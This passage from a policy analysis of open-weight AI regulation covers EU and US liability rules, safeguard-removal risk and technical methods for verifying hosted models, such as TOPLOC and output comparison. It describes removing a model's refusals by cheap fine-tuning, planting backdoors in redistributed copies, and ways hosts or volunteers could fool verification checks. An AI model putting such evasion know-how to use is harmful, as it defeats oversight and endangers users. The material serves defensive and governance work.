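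The second item is the most open to objection. Filtering could make open models less useful to people who study vaccines or track outbreaks, and the evidence that it works comes from models much smaller than those a regulator would worry about. Developers could address the first problem by offering vetted scientists a hosted model with access to the filtered material. The limited evidence is a reason to judge developers by how altered copies of their models perform, with filtering as the expected method, and to revise the rule if filtering fails in large models. Filtering used less than 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, which is little enough to justify requiring it before the evidence is complete.

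A regulator should not require developers to prove that nobody can remove a model's safeguards. No developer could prove this, so the requirement would amount to a ban on open weights. The regulator should also give developers little credit for refusal training when it estimates the risk of deliberate misuse.

Much of the rest is still research. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which fall into five groups:

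| Group | Problems | Examples of what nobody yet knows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Whether filtering works across languages, images and very large models |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How to stop a model from using dangerous text that someone supplies |
| Tests on altered models | 4 | Which attacks a test must include, and how to check thousands of models |
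| Staged release | 3 | Whether a developer can share part of a model without giving away the rest |
| Tracing released models | 3 | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes |

Some ideas in the fourth group could eventually add a stage between hosted access and published weights. A developer might keep a few of the model's layers on its own server, tie the model to approved hardware, or release it in encrypted form. For now, outsiders can often reconstruct small withheld portions, secure hardware is scarce, and the encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

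A regulator has the fewest options when the risk is hacking. Filtering training data is unproven for this risk, users can easily remove a model's refusals, and the useful and harmful skills are largely the same. If testers find that an open model is too good at breaking into networks, the regulator has no reliable safeguard to require. It can delay the release of the weights while defenders fix vulnerabilities, or refuse the release altogether.

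## Assigning legal duties to developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

Without legal duties to take precautions and compensate victims, developers will not reliably test, filter and stage their releases, and victims will not recover their losses. With a closed model, one company usually has both duties. With an open model, several parties develop, modify, host and deploy the system, and the one that causes harm may never have had any contact with the one that trained the model.

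Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model with 70 billion parameters, using 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and publishes the weights free of charge. A pseudonymous user fine-tunes it on 500 exchanges so that it answers every medical question and no longer refers people to a doctor, then uploads the altered copy to a website. A cloud company runs the copy for paying customers. One customer, a start-up in Dublin, uses it to build and sell a health app that recommends a dangerous dose of a heart drug to a user.

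| Party | What it could have done | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the Lyon company) | Filter the training data, test altered copies, delay the release | When it publishes the weights |
| Modifier (the pseudonymous uploader) | Leave the warnings in, or label the copy as unsafe for medical use | When it uploads the copy |
| Hosts (the website and the cloud company) | Remove the file, filter answers, close accounts | Never for their own services, but other copies remain |
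| Deployer (the start-up) | Test the app on medical questions, have a pharmacist check doses, switch it off | Never, while it runs the app |

A start-up that knows people will treat its model's answers as medical advice is in the best position to prevent the resulting harm. But if a criminal downloads the same model to attack a hospital's network, the deployer is the attacker, and a legal duty won't make him careful. Hosts can slow him down a little, and the developer could have acted only before the release. A sensible law would therefore put most of the responsibility for accidents on deployers, and most of the responsibility for dangerous abilities on developers before they release a model.

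### What the EU excuses open developers from

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training the Lyon model took ten times that many operations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission explained who has to meet them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

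An ordinary provider has four main duties:

1. keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for;
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need;
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, excuses a provider of an open model from the first two duties. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary, and it must cooperate with the authorities. To qualify, it has to use a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and distribute the model, and it has to publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data, so a model can qualify without being open-source AI in the strict sense.

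Charging money can end the exception. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the Commission treats requiring payment for commercial use as monetisation, and usually treats demanding users' personal data the same way. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail this test because it requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with the company. Uploading a model to an open repository is not monetisation by itself, according to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A developer that loses the exception has more paperwork but can still publish the weights.

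The exception also ends if the model presents a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese training runs exceed this threshold, while Covenant-72B is far below it. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks it creates, including risks to safety and of losing control of the model. The excused duties concern transparency. Publishing a model already provides some transparency, since a company that downloads the weights can study them directly, but it does not reduce the danger a model poses.

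Some of the systemic-risk duties fit open models badly. For example, developers have to protect their models against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download them. They also cannot monitor how others use the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty and encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it.

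A decentralised project also raises the question of who the provider is. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, from the law firm Freshfields, explains that when several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, though it may be the group itself. This approach works for a network with an organiser, such as Prime Intellect's. If strangers ever train a model without an organiser, regulators could name the group as the provider but would have no office to contact and no bank account from which to collect a fine.

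### Why a small fine-tune does not make someone a provider

The pseudonymous uploader changed the Lyon model's behaviour considerably, but would almost certainly not become a provider under the Act. A modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³ operations.

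The earlier rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives the size of the fine-tune. If each of the 500 exchanges is 1,000 tokens long and the modifier goes through them three times, the model trains on 1.5 million tokens:

> 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 530,000 times too small to count. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²³ instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The fine-tune would still be about 53,000 times too small under the 10²³ rule. Even fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, the amount *Deep Ignorance* used to attack its filtered models, would be 2,600 times too small to meet the original threshold.

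At $2 an hour for a processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the computing needed to remove the warnings costs about $1, while reaching the threshold costs about $460,000. A publisher that spent $460,000 training the model on Icelandic literature would become a provider, even though the training had not made the model more dangerous.

Lawyers might still argue that a change can be significant even if it takes little computing. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the test as case by case, with the one-third figure as a general presumption. Removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk could significantly change that risk with little computing. But under the narrower reading in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances,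 "specifically when" they exceed one third.

The Commission's motive is reasonable, because computing is easy to count and a test of changed behaviour would leave thousands of small businesses unsure whether adapting a model for their customers had made them providers. The duties of a provider who modifies an ordinary model are also limited. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a provider has to document only the modification, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. The full set of systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, applies only to those who modify a systemic-risk model. Even if the rule covered the uploader of the medical copy, the authorities couldn't find that person to obtain the required document.

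A rule about conduct would be more useful for dangerous models. It could prohibit knowingly distributing a copy with the safeguards removed if the original model exceeds a set level of ability in biology or hacking. It could also require hosts to remove such copies once they know of them. The rule has to require knowledge because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. It would also need an exemption for researchers who privately share such copies to test defences. The rule would not stop the first person from removing a model's safeguards, but it would make the resulting copy harder for others to find.

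### Stewards of open-source software

European lawmakers faced similar problems with open-source software, which volunteers write and companies build into their products. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. The European Commission explains that the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that sells a router is responsible for the security of the open-source code inside it, but a volunteer who wrote that code as a hobby is not.

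The open-source steward falls between them. It is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use without being their manufacturer. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a widely used program. A steward's duties, set out in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, are much lighter than a manufacturer's. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* says the Act's first reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and that the Commission has published 80 pages of guidance on matters such as when a project counts as commercial, for instance because it sells a paid edition.

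A role like the steward's would suit a university or nonprofit that publishes an open model. It could provide an address for reporting faults, warn known users and publish corrected versions without controlling anyone's copy. In the Lyon example, a steward that learned the model often got drug doses wrong could warn businesses. Most would want the correction, but the person who deliberately removed the warnings would not install it. These light duties can reduce accidents, but they are not enough for a model with dangerous abilities, whoever publishes it.

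### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Each party in the Lyon example would be in a different position under these rules.

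The start-up is the easiest party to hold liable. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even when the software's author is exempt. The user can therefore claim against the start-up without knowing who altered the model, and the start-up cannot exclude the claim in its terms of service.

The Lyon company might be liable too. The directive covers products a business supplies free of charge, so a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially. A university that published the same model would probably be exempt. The directive's examples of software include AI systems but not weights alone, so a court may first have to decide whether a file of weights is a product. The company would argue that the defect probably did not exist when it published the model, since the modifier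 removed the warnings later. The user could reply that the company should have foreseen this, because anyone could remove the warnings for a dollar. The user's argument seems weak for a health app built on somebody else's altered copy, but stronger if the harm came from an ability the developer itself had put into the model.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Unlike the one-third rule, this test does not depend on the amount of computing used, so the one-dollar fine-tune could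 qualify as substantial. But the uploader gave the copy away as a private person, which probably puts them outside the directive. The condition about foreseen changes could also give modifiers a defence when a developer has tested altered copies before release, as regulators should want. The developer would have foreseen the removal of its safeguards, and a modifier could cite that to argue that the change was not substantial.

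Hosts are last in line for liability. If a user cannot identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. A cloud company selling access to the altered copy might well count as a distributor, or as the manufacturer if it offers the model under its own brand. A website that only offers free downloads probably counts as neither. An online marketplace risks liability only if an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was providing the product.

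The directive does not cover many of the harms people fear from open models. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. The small firms in the earlier ransom example could not claim because they are companies. A pensioner who lost her savings to a convincing fake letter from her bank could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Both would have to rely on other national law.

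The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a date the law firm Matheson still gave on 4 December in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so the 1985 directive governs that release, but the new one covers an app built on K3 and launched in January. National parliaments also have to pass laws to put the directive into effect. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Matheson reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by December. A private person generally cannot use a directive against a company until it becomes national law, so the Dublin user might have to wait for the Irish parliament.

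### The American testing framework and its exemption

American federal rules on the most capable models are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a programme in which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials completed the framework in early August. It is meant to test models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had not published it as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026), so its reported exemption for open models is known only from people who described private conversations. Three of them told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the framework would focus on the top products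 of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There are sensible arguments for the exemption. Open models have mostly been weaker than the best closed ones, so limited testing staff should start with the strongest models. Moonshot probably would not volunteer a model for American inspection. The government can also test open models without anyone's consent once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Straits Times reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports open-source AI and told a conference in August that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished.

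None of these is a good reason to exempt open models as a class. Officials can only learn whether a particular open model is weaker by testing it, and both K3 and GLM-5.3 were clearly better at hacking than earlier open models. Testing before release also matters more for an open model, because the developer of a closed one can still add filters or close accounts afterwards. Cairncross's objection is that rules go out of date, but an exemption based on how a model is released will too if open models become more capable. Officials can update a test of ability as better ones appear.

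A rule based on capability would exempt harmless open models. Suppose the government tested any model, open or closed, that could complete the simulated network attack from the K3 assessment in at least one of ten attempts. The rule would cover K3 and the strongest closed models, but almost none of the two million models on Hugging Face. Developers would need a cheap first test to find out whether their models met the threshold, which would have to cover biology as well as hacking. Dario Amodei's testing proposal follows the same logic.

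The exemption does limited harm while the tests are voluntary, because no developer has to take part. The main harm is that American developers of open models lose an established way to have government experts examine a model before its release. The exemption would do much more harm if Congress made the tests compulsory and kept it. Developers that expected to fail would then have an incentive to avoid the test by publishing the weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

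### The House bill and the state laws

The main federal bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page draft that two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft covered developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Independent auditors would check compliance every six months, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million each per day, paid to the government rather than to victims.

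Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review, while companies that only use other people's AI tools would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The most disputed part of the package would stop states for three years from regulating how developers build models. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), so they would keep power over most deployers and many hosts.

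Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require audits when developers use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, so she would probably have to reintroduce hers. A stronger bill would then have a good chance in the House. In the Senate, 56 votes are four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the president could veto the bill.

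So far, only states have passed binding American laws specifically for frontier models. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It imposes its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on those with more than $500 million in revenue, and it has no exception for open weights. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, think the federal draft drew on all three. The main test in these laws is the size of the developer and its models, whether or not it publishes the weights. The federal draft's threshold, for instance, would cover Meta, which has released open models.

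This equal treatment has had little effect on open models so far, because most of the leading ones are Chinese and none of those had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October. California's threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the largest Chinese models could have the strictest duties under EU law without having any under California's law. The Lyon company and the pseudonymous modifier would also be far below California's threshold. A threshold based on tested ability would avoid this gap, but a state agency would need staff who can run the tests.

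### Fault, strict liability and safe harbours

A legislature can encourage developers to take care, without specifying every precaution, by making them pay for harm. Under fault liability, a victim must show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. A safe harbour protects developers who followed a stated standard from liability.

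The choice affects open developers differently from companies that sell access. Suppose that publishing a model earns its developer $5 million in new business and benefits everyone else by $20 million. The model will cause $10 million of harm as it stands, or $4 million if the developer first spends $2 million on safety work.

| Rule | Developer's cost with the safety work | Developer's cost without it | What the developer does | Loss left with victims |
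|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, always provable | $2 million | $10 million | Does the work and publishes | $4 million |
| Fault, provable one time in ten | $2 million | $1 million | Skips the work and publishes | $9 million |
| Strict liability | $6 million | $10 million | Does not publish | None |
| Safe harbour, with strict liability outside it | $2 million | $10 million | Does the work and publishes | $4 million |

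If the developer does the work and publishes, society gains $19 million after subtracting the harm and the cost of the work. Strict liability prevents this release because the developer would pay $6 million to earn $5 million. Unlike a car maker, which can add the expected cost of accidents to the price of its cars, a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. Most of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

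Fault liability works well only if victims can prove carelessness. That is hard with AI, because the company holds the evidence about how it trained and tested its model. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill such gaps, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so fault claims remain under national law. The Product Liability Directive gives victims more help. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or its link to the damage when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. Britain may move in the same direction. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend strict liability to software and AI, and expects to report in late 2027.

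A safe harbour for developers who meet a safety standard can keep worthwhile releases legal without letting developers skip safety work, but only if the standard reduces harm. If it required $2 million of refusal training that a modifier could remove for a dollar, the developer would be immune from liability while deliberate misuse continued almost unchanged. Industry would also have reasons to lobby for a standard that is cheap to meet, and a standard written in 2026 may not cover the dangers of 2028.

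European law has something similar for dealings with regulators. Under Article 53 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their duties. This does not protect them from claims by injured people. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, but following the rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though states may remove this defence for some products.

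Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, proposes safe harbours tailored to AI that people run on their own machines, where regulators cannot see it. A good safe harbour for open developers would require them to have altered copies of their models independently tested, publish the results and respond promptly to reported faults. It should expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews the standard, and a developer that hid a bad result should lose its protection. Models above a danger threshold should not qualify, because good paperwork should not be enough for their developers to satisfy the law.

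Deployers who sell to consumers have a much weaker case for protection. The Dublin start-up charges for its app, chose the altered copy and could have tested it. If such companies faced strict liability, while the developer faced fault liability with a safe harbour, most of the cost of accidents would fall on the party that can prevent them and include that cost in its price.

### When the modifier is anonymous or has no money

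Even if a court held the pseudonymous uploader liable, the user would have nobody to collect from. Licence terms do not solve this problem, because they are hard to enforce and unlikely to deter someone willing to remove a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of enforcement with the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

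Victims can claim against the next party in the chain. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, the Product Liability Directive lets the victim claim the full amount from either, so the start-up would have to pay even if it could not recover the money from the modifier. If the start-up has gone bankrupt, the user could try to claim from the cloud company. The one-month rule gives commercial hosts a reason to learn who supplies their models, because a host that knows its supplier only by a pseudonym may have to pay in the supplier's place. Lawmakers could extend the rule to free download sites when they host altered copies of highly capable models. Extending it to every model would drive away many harmless contributors who prefer not to give their names.

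Compulsory insurance would help when a deployer can be identified but couldn't afford to compensate victims. A start-up selling medical advice through an app could need a policy before launch, and the insurer would have reason to ask which model the app uses and who altered it. When no deployer can be identified, only a common fund can pay. The directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to claim from, preferably without public money. European countries already have such funds, financed by motor insurers, for people hit by drivers who are never found. If harm from untraceable copies came to $30 million a year and commercial hosts earned $3 billion a year from running open models, a 1% levy on those earnings would cover it. A flat levy would charge careful and careless hosts the same rate, so hosts that accept models from unidentified suppliers should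 pay a higher one.

Neither insurance nor a fund of this size could pay for a catastrophe. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, whether an attack with its model costs $2 billion or a trillion, so the threat of being sued gives it no more reason to prevent the larger attack than the smaller one. The law therefore has to make developers test a model for abilities that could cause harm on that scale before they release it.

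## Verifying which model is running and who answers for an agent

A developer's test results apply only to the model tested. The Dublin start-up in the earlier example might have tested the Lyon company's original model, with its warnings intact, and then bought answers from a cloud company that had loaded the altered copy. Both models would have produced plausible text, so the start-up needs a way to check which one it is paying for. A regulator that has approved only one of the two models also needs a way to check which one is running.

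Some hosts serve models that differ from the ones they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts' versions of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. A host saves money by running a smaller or compressed model, but some differences are accidental. Anthropic took weeks to notice a fault in its own service that suppressed the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that undisclosed swaps also invalidate any benchmark that researchers run through an outside host.

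The model in use can differ from the assessed one in several ways:

- *Swapping.* The host runs a different model, usually a smaller one.
- *Compression.* Someone stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The model then fits on a cheaper machine, but its answers change slightly.
- *Poisoning.* Someone who redistributes the file has planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it.
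- *Hidden modification.* The host fine-tunes the model or adds standing instructions without telling its customers.
- *Cheating in a network.* A participant returns false results to collect a payment.

### Hashes, signatures and compressed copies

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. In model signing, the publisher hashes its files and signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation. A match proves that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the file is safe, because a publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor.

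However, most people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy, often made by a third party, instead of the signed file. That party can sign its copy too, but the signature proves only who made it. To check that the copy is a faithful compression of the original, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the results. Builders of ordinary software have shown that this kind of check is possible on a large scale. Over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when rebuilt.

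*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression from the record alone, although 148 had the necessary weights and data available. The missing information was the build environment (such as the compiler and its rounding settings), which the usual file format has no field for.

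Fixing this would take little work. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on the most common type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting made all the machines they tested produce the same results, and it worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06%. A site such as Hugging Face could ask uploaders to use that setting or record their own.

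Without an exact match, a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding. That would be 140 million weights in the 70-billion-parameter Lyon model. A carefully aimed edit escaped their statistical test. Even exact matching can't detect harm that is already in the full-precision weights, because an untampered compression will reproduce it.

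### Tracing a model's ancestry

A hash can't identify a model once someone has legitimately modified it, because every modification changes the hash. A government that bans Chinese models from its own systems would still want to know whether an American company's product is derived from Kimi.

Casper and colleagues review the available techniques. A developer can put a watermark into a model's weights, but compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make the watermark undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to judge whether their developers trained them independently. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping the relationships between all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The existing methods also don't account well for models merged from several parents or trained on another model's outputs, and they can fail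 when someone modifies a model and deliberately hides its connection to the original.

Proof of training would be the most useful of these techniques to a regulator. A developer could use this cryptographic record to show, for example, that it had left dangerous biology out of the training data. Producing the record for a model trained on trillions of tokens is far too expensive today, so a regulator that requires developers to filter their data has to rely on the developer's account and on tests of altered copies of the model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other safeguards for tracing a model's ancestry in the documentation of 16 leading families of open models.

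### Comparing a host with a reference copy

The customer of a hosted model cannot hash the weights, because the host has them. A checker can instead put the same questions to a trusted copy, but has to look for statistical differences between the two sets of answers, because even the same model can answer the same question differently. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order changes with how busy the server is. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

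Some tests use only the text that a host returns, so they don't need its cooperation, but they work less well on small models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier distinguished compressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on an 8-billion-parameter one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a test in which the host also releases summary data. At a setting that wrongly accuses one honest host in a hundred, the test often caught nearly all the compressed versions of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it caught 8-bit compression only 11% of the time on mathematics and 4% on programming.

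Karvonen and colleagues get better results by removing the deliberate randomness. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score, and the host's software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. A checker who has the weights and knows the seed can work out which token an honest host would have picked, and then calculate:

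> gap = noisy score of the checker's token − noisy score of the host's token

If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens from honest hosts. Rounding can reverse a near-tie and produce a small gap. A different or compressed model produces more and larger gaps. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens distinguished 4-bit compression from honest service almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. In one model, a slight change in the amount of randomness was hard to detect when honest hosts used different types of processor.

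The method requires nothing extra from the host, and customers of open-weight models can already use it by requesting answers generated without randomness, which removes the need for the seed. Its main weakness is that a dishonest host may recognise a test and run the right model only then, or swap models for only some customers. An auditor should therefore send questions that look like ordinary customer requests and keep sending them after the first check.

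### TOPLOC

Another approach is to have the host send evidence of its internal calculations with every answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method for doing this, developed mostly at Prime Intellect, which needed to check the work of strangers.

1. For each token, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At every 32nd token, the host picks out the 128 largest. Rounding errors mostly affect small numbers, so the large ones should be nearly the same on any honest machine.
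2. The host treats each number's position and value as a point and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points. It sends the 128 coefficients, which take up 258 bytes with a little extra data. Sending the full lists for 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes.
3. The checker feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once instead of writing them one at a time, so this is much faster than producing the answer.
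4. The checker compares its 128 largest numbers with the host's. A computer stores a number in two parts, a power of two and some finer digits. The checker accepts the proof if no more than 38 of the 128 powers differ and the differences in the finer digits stay below set limits.

In the tests, honest hosts with different processors and software had at most 28 mismatches. Swapping the model produced at least 125, and even adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. With the limit set at 38 mismatches, Ong and colleagues recorded no false alarms and no missed cheats. Producing the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1%.

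These results come from the method's inventors, who tested four models and compared 16-bit with 32-bit calculation. They acknowledge that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation is small, and Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, say TOPLOC fails to detect such minor changes. A host can also cheat by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the text through the advertised model once to produce a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues write that the proof establishes "*reconstructability* rather than *generation authenticity*", meaning that the advertised model could have processed the text but may not have written it.

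TOPLOC has difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning, which is enough to remove a model's refusals. This is its most important limitation for safety, because a proof that reliably exposes a swapped model might miss a change that matters much more.

The checker also needs the weights, which the owner of a closed model won't provide. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by showing mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. *NanoZK* (2026) describes such a system for detecting swapped models, undisclosed compression and canned answers. The obstacle has been computing time. Ong and colleagues calculate that with zkLLM, an earlier system, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

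### Hardware attestation

An attestation is signed evidence that others can check. In hardware attestation, the sealed processors mentioned earlier measure the program and data they have loaded and sign a statement of what they are running. A customer who trusts the chip's manufacturer can confirm which model is running without rerunning anything. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses sealed hardware only to run a slow reference version of the model, and compares the host's ordinary output with it.

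The statement proves only that a particular program ran, and anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can forge it. It helps the authorities only if they have a right to see it. The table compares how each check handles particular changes.

| Change | Signature (downloads only) | Comparing outputs | TOPLOC | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | Detects it | Usually detects it | Detects it, unless the advertised model makes the proofs | Detects it |
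| Compression | Useful only if others can repeat the compression | Can miss it in small models | Narrow margin at 8 bits | Detects it |
| Refusals removed by light fine-tuning | Detects it | Detects it if the auditor asks harmful questions | May miss it | Detects it |
| Secret instructions | Does not apply | May miss them | Detected those tested | Detects them if the statement covers them |
| A backdoor in the developer's own release | Misses it | Misses it without the trigger | Misses it | Misses it |

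The last row shows why models need testing before release as well as verification afterwards. All of these checks compare a model with a reference, so they don't help if the reference is bad.

### How decentralised training copes with faults and cheats

Decentralised training depends on such checks because its organisers don't know most of the people whose machines they use. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) explains how Prime Intellect handled this. Volunteers' machines ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, doing about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster that adjusted the weights.

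Faulty machines were easier to handle. Each machine regularly signalled that it was working, and the coordinating software removed any that missed too many signals but let them rejoin later. Each machine also hashed the weights it received and discarded damaged copies before using them.

Dishonest volunteers had several ways to save effort, and Jaghouar and colleagues had a check for each:

- A volunteer might choose easy problems, so a formula based on the machine's address and the current step assigned them.
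- A volunteer might cut answers short. The network therefore rejected an answer that stopped early unless the model gave stopping there a probability of more than 10%.
- A volunteer might use the wrong model, which TOPLOC would reveal.
- A volunteer might have a small model write the answers and use the real one only for the proofs. The real model would then find many of the tokens improbable, and the checkers looked for that pattern.

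The checkers examined only a random sample of submissions, usually within a minute. When a submission failed, the software discarded it, penalised the volunteer and expelled the machine.

Checking only a sample of the work can be enough to deter cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. A volunteer earns $1 for a batch that costs 80 cents to compute honestly and 10 cents to fake. Checkers examine one batch in ten, and anyone they catch loses the payment and a deposit. An honest volunteer makes 20 cents a batch. A cheat averages 90 cents in payments, minus the 10 cents spent on faking and a tenth of the deposit. Any deposit above $6 therefore makes cheating less profitable than honest work.

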